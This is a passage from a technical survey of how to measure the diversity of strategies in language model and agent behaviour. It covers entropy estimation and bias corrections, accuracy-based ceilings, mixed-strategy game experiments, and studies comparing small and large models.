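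Grouping answers by meaning comes closer to counting strategies. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, study a method that puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calculates the entropy of the groups. They applied it to factual questions. For plans, the groups would need to be checked against human coders' groupings, because two descriptions of the same strategy may include different details and so not imply each other.

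### Why next-word entropy is not strategy entropy

Researchers who have access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the entropy of each next token without coding anything. Averaged over a text, this mostly measures wording. If the text determines the strategy, then

total token entropy = strategy entropy + entropy of the wording, given the strategy.

Suppose S and L each write a 50-token plan in which one token names the route. S words the rest of the plan the same way every time, so its average entropy per token is 1.28/50 = 0.03 nats. L chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of the other 49 positions, so its average is 0.69 nats. L is therefore far more varied by token entropy, even though its range of strategies is narrower.

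Training can also lower token entropy without narrowing the range of strategies. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of strategic phrases in reasoning, reports that token entropy collapsed while the entropy of strategies stayed high. Most tokens in a solution are routine, so a model can become nearly certain of them and still vary its strategy.

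If the model reasons before it acts, its range of choices has to be measured over repeated full runs, because the probabilities at the token that names the action depend on the reasoning already written. Once the model has written "the garden is quickest today", the word "garden" may be almost certain, even though the reasoning in another run would have led to the kitchen.

### What small samples do to the figures

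Putting the observed shares into the entropy formula gives a "plug-in" estimate, which is too low on average. Eight draws can show at most eight different strategies, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 8 = 2.08 nats whatever the model does. It also falls short well below that ceiling, because rare strategies often fail to appear. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves the general result and gives the approximate size of the error:

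bias ≈ −(K − 1)/2N,

for K strategies and N runs. With K = 4 and N = 8, the estimate is about 0.19 nats too low. For model S, the exact average over all possible samples of eight is 1.06 nats, which is 0.22 below the true value of 1.28.

Measuring more situations does not remove this error. If a model chose like S in each of 200 situations and the experimenter drew eight runs in each, the average of the 200 estimates would be close to 1.06, and the 1,600 draws would give a small margin of error around this wrong number. Unequal sample sizes are worse, because two identical copies of S would appear to differ by about 0.2 nats if one had eight runs and the other had 100.

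The Jensen-Shannon divergence, by contrast, is biased upward. Two identical copies of S with eight runs each will show an average divergence of about 0.12 nats, almost as much as the true divergence between S and L. To check for this, researchers can shuffle the runs between the two models many times and recalculate the divergence each time. If the shuffled data often give a divergence as large as the original, the models may not differ.

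This problem may affect a result from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) compared the moves of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 with those of an optimal player and a random one. The models' moves diverged further from both as disks were added, and the researchers concluded that the models had fallen into fixed patterns. But they did not repeat the trials, and if a model visits a position only once, only one move can be recorded there. With three legal moves, that gives a divergence of 0.46 bits from random play, the same as for a player who always makes the same move there. Larger puzzles have many more positions, so if the models visited more of them only once, the divergence could rise even if the models' range of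 choices had not narrowed. Su and colleagues also found that the models often repeated earlier sequences of moves when they returned to a position, which is better evidence for fixed patterns.

#### Corrections

The simplest correction, Miller-Madow, adds the expected shortfall back. The true number of strategies is usually unknown, so, as *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) sets out, the formula uses the number observed:

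corrected entropy = plug-in entropy + (K_observed − 1)/2N.

Suppose that eight runs of model S go through the hall four times, the kitchen three times and the garden once. The plug-in entropy is 0.97 nats, and the correction adds 2/16, giving 1.10. This is still below the true value of 1.28, because the correction counts only the routes that appear in the sample and so omits the cellar. S has a 43 per cent chance of never using the cellar in eight runs. Over all possible samples of eight, the correction reduces the average error for S from 0.22 to 0.07 nats.

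The Chao-Shen correction is meant to account for strategies that have not appeared in the sample. It estimates coverage, the share of the model's choices made up by the observed strategies, as 1 − f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of strategies seen exactly once. In the example, coverage is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The method multiplies the observed shares by this figure to make room for unseen strategies, and gives more weight to observed strategies that a sample of this size could easily have missed. The corrected entropy in the example is 1.15 nats.

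McCabe and colleagues compared the Chao-Shen and plug-in estimates on five models and four sets of questions, with ten answers to each question. The true values were unknown, so they measured error against an estimate based on 100 answers and the models' own probabilities. The Chao-Shen estimate was closer to this reference than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Their own variant of Chao-Shen, which also uses the similarity between answers, was closer still. In one of the hardest cases, Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, the average squared error was 1.79 with the plug-in estimate, 1.10 with Chao-Shen and 0.69 with the variant.

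No correction can make up for a sample that is far too small. If every run uses a different strategy, estimated coverage is zero and the Chao-Shen formula gives no usable estimate. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several corrections on measurements from neural networks. Where data were sparse, Miller-Madow produced negative values, which are impossible and therefore easy to recognize as errors. The coverage-based corrections also failed, but their errors were harder to notice because the results were plausible and close to the uncorrected ones. According to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), the plug-in estimate becomes reliable only when there are many more samples than categories.

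Whole trajectories easily break that rule. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, no game can end before the fifth move, and two players who move at random have 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 possible five-move openings. The trajectory entropy is therefore at least 9.6 nats, but the entropy of a sample of 200 games cannot exceed ln 200 = 5.3 nats. Coding the trajectories into a few strategies first allows a much more accurate estimate from the same number of games.

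The sum of squared shares can be estimated from fewer runs. The estimate is the share of all pairs of runs that chose the same strategy, Σ n(n − 1)/[N(N − 1)], where n is the number of runs that chose each strategy and N is the total number of runs. It is correct on average for any sample of at least two runs. In the sample of eight above, it is 18/56 = 0.32, close to the true 0.30. Squaring the observed shares and adding them would give 0.41, which is too high because it also counts each run as matching itself.

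#### Equal samples and intervals

Rarefaction makes unequal samples comparable by reducing them to the same size. *Characteristics of tropical human-modified forests after 20 years of natural regeneration* describes the procedure for trees, which is to repeatedly draw smaller random samples and average the number of species in them. If 100 runs of S and L matched their probabilities exactly, random subsets of eight would contain 3.4 strategies on average for S and 1.9 for L. The same procedure works for entropy. It compares both models at the same number of runs but doesn't remove the bias, so the result should be labeled as what eight runs would show.

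Any of these figures needs a margin of error. The bootstrap provides one by drawing a new sample of the same size from the observed runs, with replacement, recalculating the measure, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Sha and colleagues resampled separately for each opponent and for each side the model played, which kept the mix of games constant. To compare two models, they calculated the difference in each resample, which is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. If the conclusion is meant to hold beyond the situations tested, the bootstrap needs to resample the situations as well as the runs.

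A bootstrap cannot draw a strategy that is absent from the observed runs. If a model chooses the hall in all eight runs, every resample has an entropy of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. Yet a model that chose other routes 31 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of choosing the hall in all eight runs.

### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | What to watch for |
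|---|---|---|
| Does a model choose from a narrower range than another? | Exponential of entropy, with the inverse of the summed squares beside it | Use equal numbers of runs, correct for bias, and average the entropies over situations before taking the exponential |
| How often will two copies do the same thing? | Share of pairs of runs that match | Barely affected by rare strategies |
| How many strategies will a few attempts turn up? | Number of strategies, rarefied to that many runs | Depends on the number chosen |
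| Do different models choose alike? | Jensen-Shannon divergence, with each model's favourite | Small samples inflate it |
| Does an agent vary its next move? | Average action entropy over a fixed set of situations | May include situations that the agent rarely reaches |
| Does an agent vary its whole course of action? | Entropy of coded trajectories | Keep opponents, starting states and step limits the same |
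| Do free-text plans differ in meaning? | Vendi score or mean embedding distance | Neither counts strategies |
| Does the wording vary? | Distinct word sequences | Can rise while the range of strategies falls |

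## Telling lost range from better judgement

When a model learns to avoid strategies that fail, its range falls even if it keeps every strategy that works. Suppose the cellar route never works, and an agent takes it in 40 per cent of runs and each of the other three routes in 20 per cent. If training teaches the agent to avoid the cellar and it spreads its runs evenly over the other routes, its entropy falls from 1.33 to 1.10 nats, though it has lost no useful strategy. Low entropy alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has lost useful range. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can calculate the most range possible at a given accuracy, compare only correct answers, or use situations in which the right behaviour is a known mix of strategies.

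### How much range accuracy allows

Take a situation with n legal actions, of which k are optimal, and a model that picks an optimal one with probability a. Its entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(a) + a × (entropy among the optimal actions) + (1 − a) × (entropy among the others),

where H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong split. The other two entropies are greatest when the model spreads its choices evenly within each group, so the greatest possible total is

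H_max = H(a) + a ln k + (1 − a) ln(n − k).

With six legal actions, the ceiling in nats is:

| Accuracy | One optimal action | Three optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.10 |

If only one action is optimal, a perfectly accurate model always chooses it, so its entropy is zero and no range has been lost. If three actions are optimal, a perfectly accurate model can have an entropy as high as 1.10 nats by choosing equally among them, so accuracy does not explain why such a model would have an entropy of only 0.2 nats.

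The same split also puts a floor on entropy, so a model that is right 90 per cent of the time in a situation has an entropy of at least H(0.9) = 0.33 nats there. A model with an average accuracy of 90 per cent can have an average entropy of 0.2 nats only if its accuracy differs between situations, for instance if it is always right in most of them and always wrong in a few. The ceiling should therefore be calculated from the accuracy in each situation and then averaged.

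Sha and colleagues used this ceiling in their tic-tac-toe study and found that fine-tuned models often fell well below it. They used the formula above with base-2 logarithms, so 1.42 nats becomes 2.05 bits. They averaged the ceiling over the board positions, plotted it against mean accuracy, and stated that no policy with the same mean accuracy could have a higher mean entropy. That is not true if the curve assumes equal accuracy in every position. Suppose that five of six moves are optimal in one position and one of six in another. A player who moves at random averages 50 per cent accuracy across the two positions and has an entropy of 1.79 nats in each, but the formula gives a ceiling of only 1.50 nats if accuracy is set to 50 per cent in both.

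Small samples bias entropy estimates downward, which can also create a gap where none exists. With Sha and colleagues' eight moves per position, a player exactly at the 1.42 ceiling would average about 1.12 nats, and a perfect player who chose evenly among three optimal moves would average 0.96 instead of 1.10. A simple remedy is to simulate a player at the ceiling, sample as many moves from it as from the model, and compare the two results.

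The ceiling also depends on a correct list of optimal moves. Sha and colleagues' solver searched three of the games exactly but looked only four moves ahead in the largest, so its list for that game is approximate. Some optimal moves may also be mirror images of each other. A player who always takes the left-hand one has low entropy over moves but has arguably not given up a strategy.

### Comparing only correct answers

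Outside small games, nobody can usually list every optimal action, but it may still be possible to check whether an attempt succeeded. The obvious next step is to count the different correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts. This count rises with accuracy, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out. If a model is right with probability P, and a share q_c of its correct answers use solution c, the expected number of different correct solutions in K attempts is

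Σ_c [1 − (1 − P q_c)^K].

Suppose a model is right in 20 per cent of attempts and divides its correct answers evenly among four solutions. In eight attempts, it finds an average of 1.35 different correct solutions. After training, it is right every time but uses one solution in 85 per cent of attempts and each of the other three in 5 per cent. It now finds an average of 2.01 different correct solutions in eight attempts, even though its correct answers are much more concentrated on one solution.

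D'Aliberti and colleagues instead use the probability that two correct answers differ, 1 − Σ q_c², which falls from 0.75 to 0.27 in this example. They applied it to puzzles with several valid solutions, using a program to identify which solution each answer contained. On 128 graph-colouring problems, which involve colouring the points of a network under certain rules, all 1,024 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95.1 per cent of the time. Better judgement cannot explain that repetition if the only goal is a valid colouring, though the result does not show whether the model ever had a wider range.

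Ignoring wrong answers is not always enough to remove the influence of accuracy. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a measure called effective entropy, which adds up −p ln p over correct outputs only. If Z is the probability of a correct output, then

effective entropy = Z × (entropy among correct outputs) − Z ln Z.

A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and has an entropy of 2 nats among its correct outputs scores 1.17. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with an entropy of 1.2 nats gets the same score, although its effective number of correct options is 3.3, compared with 7.4 for the first. The paper acknowledges that the measure mixes accuracy with range, and it tests range separately.

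That separate test is a good model for others to copy. It compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. One is GRPO, a common form of RLVR that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. The other, VEPO, adds a reward for effective entropy. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to each of 500 problems. The researchers kept the 441 problems on which both models had at least eight correct solutions.
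2. They drew exactly eight correct solutions per model for each problem, and averaged the results over 10,000 such draws.
3. They removed the final answers, pooled both models' solutions to the same problem, and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings.
4. They set the similarity threshold using pairs of solutions that two mathematicians had labelled as the same strategy or different ones, without knowing which method had produced them. The mathematicians labelled 600 pairs with a kappa of 0.82. On pairs held back for checking, the grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84.

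| Per problem, from eight correct solutions | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy clusters | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of the largest cluster | 68% | 61% |

The difference of 0.37 clusters has a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.50. It shrank only slightly, to 0.31 when the researchers used another embedding model and to 0.34 when they matched the solutions by length. The model with the narrower range did not show better judgement, since 84.8 per cent of its solutions to the full set of problems were correct, against 85.5 per cent for the model with the wider range.

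Matching within each problem matters because a more accurate model also solves harder problems, which may have fewer routes to the answer. If all its correct answers were pooled, it could look narrow just because it solved more. Matching also limits the comparison to problems that both models solve fairly often. The study doesn't include the model before either kind of training, so it shows that VEPO left a wider range than GRPO but not how much range GRPO removed. Its strategies are written mathematical arguments, and the equivalent for an agent would be eight successful runs per model on each task, coded by what the agent did.

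*DyJR* (2026) counted strategies in correct solutions and in wrong ones that were coherent. GPT-5.6 Sol grouped 16 solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems by strategy. The base model used more strategies than the trained ones, but some of the extra strategies may not work. Karouzos and colleagues measured the removal of errors separately from narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3, and found that the balance between the two depended on the task.

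#### Avoiding a strategy and being unable to use it

A model might show good judgement about its own abilities by avoiding a valid strategy that it would carry out badly. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, a solution might begin "4 ×" or "5 −". A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which valid openings a model had stopped using.

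Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and examined openings that the final version rarely chose. Without help, the final version completed a valid solution through one of these openings in 1.8 per cent of attempts. When the researchers wrote the opening for it, the rate rose to 21.2 per cent. An earlier version given the same help succeeded in 11.3 per cent of attempts, so the model had become better at using these openings while choosing them less. This is strong evidence of lost range. The final version's preference for other openings may still have been partly sensible, because its unaided attempts succeeded 28.5 per cent of the time, although that figure covers all openings and problems.

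Correct answers can also differ in quality. The hall and the garden both get the parcel delivered, but if the hall takes one minute and the garden takes ten, an agent that always uses the hall has lost nothing its owner wants. The check for correctness has to include cost, delay and risk if these matter to the task.

### Situations in which the right behaviour is a spread

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always chooses heads will lose to anyone who notices, so players need to be unpredictable to play well. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. In a mixed equilibrium, both players use mixed strategies and neither can gain by changing only their own.

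In Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, the game has unequal prizes. Row's prize comes first in each cell, and k is 2, 4 or 8:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities give the *other* player the same expected payoff from either option. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects qk + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right, which are equal when p = ½. Row should therefore play Top half the time however large its prize, while Column should play Left less often as Row's prize grows. The equilibrium entropy is always 0.69 nats for Row, but for Column it is 0.69, 0.56 and 0.38 nats as k rises, so a model can vary its choices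 too much as well as too little.

Foster gave the game to six models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models made each decision in a new conversation. The prompt had twelve versions, which differed in the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they appeared. Each model answered every version 10 or 40 times.

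When the models reasoned before answering, they were close to deterministic as Row. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, similar to the 96 per cent for human players in an earlier experiment. At k = 2 Gemma chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other five models did so almost every time. Because Foster rotated the order of the actions, the overall shares were near 50 per cent, which looked like perfect mixing. Foster also read 68 replies. In all 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, usually correctly, and then settled on one action anyway. In one of them, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

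Choosing Top every time can be good judgement. Top has a higher expected payoff than Bottom whenever Column plays Left with probability greater than 1/k, and at k = 8 four of the six models did so when they played as Column. Top is therefore the right choice for a model that predicts such an opponent. Equilibrium play is correct only if the opponent might predict the model's choice.

#### Choosing the wrong mixture or failing to carry it out

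Foster's second task removes the opponent. The prompt asks the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent, and the other letter the rest of the time. Because the prompt gives the mixture, any error comes from carrying it out. Across nine stated probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent, a model that always picks the likelier letter, and splits evenly when the two are equally likely, misses the target by about 15 percentage points on average.

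The reasoning models did no better. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma and Qwen each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies, although following the instruction would have meant choosing the other letter about 666 times. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1:

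| | Top at k = 8 (target 50%), without tool | With tool | Error on stated probabilities, without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 18.7 | 1.0 |

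With the tool, all six models matched stated probabilities about as closely as the sample sizes could show. Gemma's remaining problem in the game was therefore its choice of strategy. It requested a random number in only 7 per cent of its decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, while Haiku requested one almost every time and came close to equilibrium in both roles. The comparison is imperfect because offering a random number also hints that randomising might be a good idea.

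A model can also produce the correct overall shares without randomising. In another version of the task, the models made ten decisions in a row and could see their earlier ones. When the prompt asked for an even split, five of the six came close to 50 per cent. They did this by switching letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, so each choice was usually predictable from the one before.

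Foster tested only finished models, so training may not have removed the abilities they lacked; they may never have had them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared instruction-tuned models with their own base models on a related task, answering surveys as different people would. In every model family where the comparison was possible, the tuned models were worse at reproducing a spread of answers. Yet a tuned model could describe the spread accurately when asked to do so in a single reply. This suggests that, at least for survey answers, tuning impairs how models choose rather than what they know.

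### When a narrow range is the aim

Many people who deploy agents want them to behave the same way every time. Yagubyan treats repeatable tool use as a goal in itself and proposes it as a sign of reliability that developers can check without knowing the right answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) supports this with 8,000 runs of four models. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent on tasks where the model used at most two different action sequences, but only 41 to 65 per cent on tasks where it used four or more.

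Hard tasks probably cause both the variety and the errors, so the paper checks easy tasks separately. On these, the advantage of consistency was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent's inconsistency is therefore a useful warning that it may be wrong. But making the agent more consistent would not necessarily make it right, because it can repeat the same mistake.

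Whether range has value depends on how failures occur. Suppose an obstacle blocks the hall 10 per cent of the time and the garden 30 per cent of the time, independently. An agent with one attempt should always take the hall. If it has two attempts and blockages on the second are independent of those on the first, it should take the hall twice, which succeeds 99 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for trying each route once. But if a blocked route stays blocked all day, taking the hall twice succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, while trying both routes still succeeds 97 per cent of the time. Even then, an agent that remembers its first failure can switch routes deliberately, so its choices don't need to vary between runs that start from the same situation.

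Evidence of harm therefore has to include a worse result, and preferably a comparison with a wider-ranging model that is about as accurate in ordinary conditions. The ALFWorld test that made some locations unavailable provided both. Repeated attempts provide another test. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 5.1 to 28.5 per cent between training steps 50 and 275, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 59.6 to 38.5 per cent. The later model is better for a single attempt, but the earlier one is better for someone who can run hundreds and has a program to pick out the correct answers.

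In competitive settings, the harm is what an opponent can gain. Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best response and the other half to measure how well it worked. Without the random-number tool, the opponent earned 16 to 56 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. With the tool, the gain fell to between 4 and 14 per cent for four of the models and was indistinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna. These are calculations from recorded choices, and Foster leaves open whether real opponents would learn to exploit the models. If they did, they could use one copy's habits to predict what other copies would do. When two copies of a reasoning model played Row with the same prompt and no tool, they chose the same action 90 to 100 per cent of the time in all but one case, whereas equilibrium players would agree half the time.

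## Comparing small and large models

Researchers have not found a consistent effect of model size on the range of strategies that agents choose. In one test of exploration, larger models tried more options than a smaller one. When people ask for facts or ideas, larger models tend to give fewer different answers, though usually better ones. Much of this evidence comes from text rather than actions, and the studies that recorded actions were designed to measure exploration or skill, not range.

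### Actions: how many options an agent tries

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compared the actions of the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The task was a multi-armed bandit, a standard test of how a player balances trying new options against using the best one found so far. The prompt described a room with 10 or 20 buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own average. The model pressed one button at each of 50 steps and tried to get the highest total reward. Each new prompt included a record of its earlier presses and rewards.

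The researchers measured action coverage, the share of buttons that a model pressed at least once. With ten buttons, the 2B model covered 40 per cent on average, and the 9B and 27B models covered 65 per cent. With 20 buttons, even the largest models covered only 45 per cent. A player who pressed at random for 50 steps would cover over 99 per cent of ten buttons and about 92 per cent of 20. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps and kept pressing the best one they had found, which the researchers call greediness.

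Size made a difference only when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Without reasoning, all three covered about 25 per cent of the ten buttons. The true gap between the sizes may be larger than measured, because the software pressed a random button when a reply contained no valid choice. If the 2B model made more formatting errors than the others, its own choices covered less than the 40 per cent recorded.

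However, higher coverage does not prove a wider range. Schmied and colleagues used the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm as their standard of good play. It adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons it has pressed less often. UCB tries every button once before it repeats any. If it always tries them in the same order, it covers all ten buttons even though its choice at each step has zero entropy. The larger Gemma models may likewise have explored more methodically without becoming less predictable.

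A second test comes closer to measuring range, because the researchers wrote the record of earlier presses themselves. They began with random presses, repeated the last one up to 100 times, and calculated the entropy of the model's next choice. The 2B model's entropy fell with more repetitions, and it chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27B model chose that button only 14 per cent of the time, and its entropy rose with more repetitions, so the larger model had the wider range in this situation.

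Copying its own earlier choices can reduce an agent's variety within a run but increase it across runs. Suppose a small agent picks its first button at random and then keeps pressing it. It uses only one button in each run, but over many runs it may use all ten. A larger agent might try the same six buttons in the same order in every run, which gives it more variety within a run but a narrower range across runs.

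The 27B model searched narrowly even when it could work out which button to press. When the researchers told it to calculate the UCB values before acting, it identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. Even then, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of those it had already tried. When every button had been tried at the start, it almost matched UCB's results. A narrow search can still be sensible in a short game. With 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward over 50 steps than UCB, which spends the first 20 steps trying each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short runs.

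### Actions: a different favourite at each size

The ten models in the study by Mammadli and colleagues range from 3B to 70B, and include three sizes of IBM's Granite 4.1. These three played Chicken very differently. The researchers report how often each model dared, and because Chicken has only two moves, that rate gives the whole strategy distribution:

| | Dares | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of strategies | Average score (out of 100) |
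|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3B | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| Granite 8B | 96% | 0.17 | 1.2 | 69.6 |
| Granite 30B | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 87.3 |

All three distributions are narrow, but the most common strategy changes with model size. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the 8B model and either of the others is 0.61 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. A reader might conclude that larger models take more risks after comparing only the 3B and 8B models, or the opposite after comparing only the 8B and 30B models.

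The figures do not show which of the three models has the widest range. The sampling settings could have hidden a probability of up to 10 per cent for daring in the 3B and 30B models. Their entropy could therefore be as high as 0.33 nats, above the 8B model's 0.17.

In the other families, the models differ in more than size. The 8B Llama model is from version 3.1, while the 70B model is from version 3.3. The 35B Qwen model activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it may use fewer per token than the 9B model.

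Larger models scored somewhat better overall, but the correlation between size and score was weak (0.37). It was 0.66 in Cournot Duopoly and 0.12 in Stag Hunt, where players choose between a safe option and a riskier one that requires cooperation. Scores are a poor measure of the range of strategies a model uses. In the Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. Granite 3B did this consistently and outscored several models of 24B to 70B. A model that varied its bids for the same item would have used a wider range of strategies but played less well.

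### Text: larger models make fewer different claims

In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of factual claims in models' written answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 request templates based on real conversations. They used a language model to split the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims that implied each other, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic. Samples of equal size would have understated the variety of models with many rare claims, so they rarefied the samples to equal coverage, which the Chao-Shen correction also estimates.

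Their statistical analysis, which accounts for differences between model versions, gives an estimate of about 910 effective claims per topic for medium-sized models, 219 more for small models and 186 fewer for large ones. Small models therefore made about 1.6 times as many effective claims as large ones.

Newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. Among the 70B Llama models, the newer ones made less varied claims. GPT-5, whose size OpenAI has not published, had the highest figure, 2,621. Comparing an old small model with a new large one could therefore hide the effect of size or even make it appear reversed. Adding paragraphs from web pages to the prompt raised the average by 657, more than the gap of 405 between small and large models.

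Wright and colleagues counted false claims as well as true ones, so a model that gives five different dates for the same event counts as more varied than one that always gives the right date. Some of the small models' extra variety may therefore be errors. The researchers also pooled answers to 200 differently worded requests, so their figures include variation between requests as well as variation among answers to the same request.

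### Text: more answers or better answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also measured text. They compared 18 open models on requests from real users that have many valid answers. The prompt told each model to list every answer it could think of, and the researchers repeated it until they had 50 answers. One program removed answers that meant the same as an earlier one, and another scored quality from 1 to 10. The main measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total:

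diversity coverage = (sum of the quality scores of the distinct answers) / (50 × 10).

| Family | Distinct answers, smallest model | Distinct answers, largest model | Average quality, smallest and largest | Highest diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 20.8 (1B) | 16.4 (70B) | 2.4 and 4.2 | 70B (12.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 31.4 (0.6B) | 25.2 (72B) | 3.0 and 4.5 | 14B (20.4%) |
| Gemma 3 | 31.5 (1B) | 29.2 (27B) | 3.3 and 4.3 | 12B (23.4%) |
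| OLMo 2 | 42.6 (1B) | 30.4 (32B) | 3.0 and 4.3 | 1B (23.8%) |

In every family, the largest model gave fewer distinct answers than the smallest, but their average quality was higher. The number of distinct answers did not always fall steadily with size, as Gemma's 12B model gave 33.9, more than any other Gemma model. The size with the best diversity coverage also varied by family. Mid-sized models did best in Gemma and Qwen, the largest did best in Llama, and the smallest did best in OLMo.

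OLMo's 1B and 32B models had almost the same diversity coverage (23.8 and 23.2 per cent) because the 1B model gave many weak answers and the 32B model gave fewer but better ones. Which model is more useful depends on whether weak answers have any value. If users discarded every answer that scored below 5, the 32B model would probably be more useful.

These counts do not show whether small models give more unusual answers, because a model could list 40 distinct answers that every other model also gives. They also do not show how a model behaves when it has to choose once. When Liu and colleagues asked for a single answer and repeated the request, models gave an average of 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 27.8 with the list prompt. Different models also did best with each prompt. An agent normally commits to one course of action, so its situation is closer to the single-answer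 prompt.

### Programs and stories: effective semantic diversity

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a more favourable result for large models by giving no credit for variety among outputs that do not work. They call their measure effective semantic diversity. For K outputs, its simplest form is

effective semantic diversity = (number of valid outputs with different meanings) / K.

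They applied the idea to programs and to stories. For programs, each of 108 prompts specified the input format but let the model decide what the program should compute. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on every test, even if their code differed. If a model wrote 32 programs, 20 were valid, and those 20 had eight different meanings, its effective semantic diversity would be 8/32 = 0.25.

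For their statistical comparisons, the researchers used a version calculated from pairs of outputs. A pair scores 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and behave identically, and 1 otherwise. Read literally, this means a pair with one valid and one invalid program scores 1, so the measure can credit a model for failing some of the time. A model whose 32 programs are 16 identical working ones and 16 broken ones would score 256/496 = 0.52, the same as a model whose 32 programs all work and are divided evenly between two behaviours.

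For stories, the researchers used 100 creative-writing prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair on scales from 0 to 1, and each pair's score was

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity).

Suppose a small model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4, and a large model's have a quality of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.5. The small model scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the large one scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245. The large model scores higher even though its stories are more alike, because their higher quality, which counts twice, outweighs their similarity.

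Something similar happened in the real data. The researchers paired 7B or 8B Llama models with 70B models from the same generation, with the same kind of post-training and the same prompt. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values around 0.2 are usually considered small and values above 0.8 large. A positive value means the larger models scored higher.

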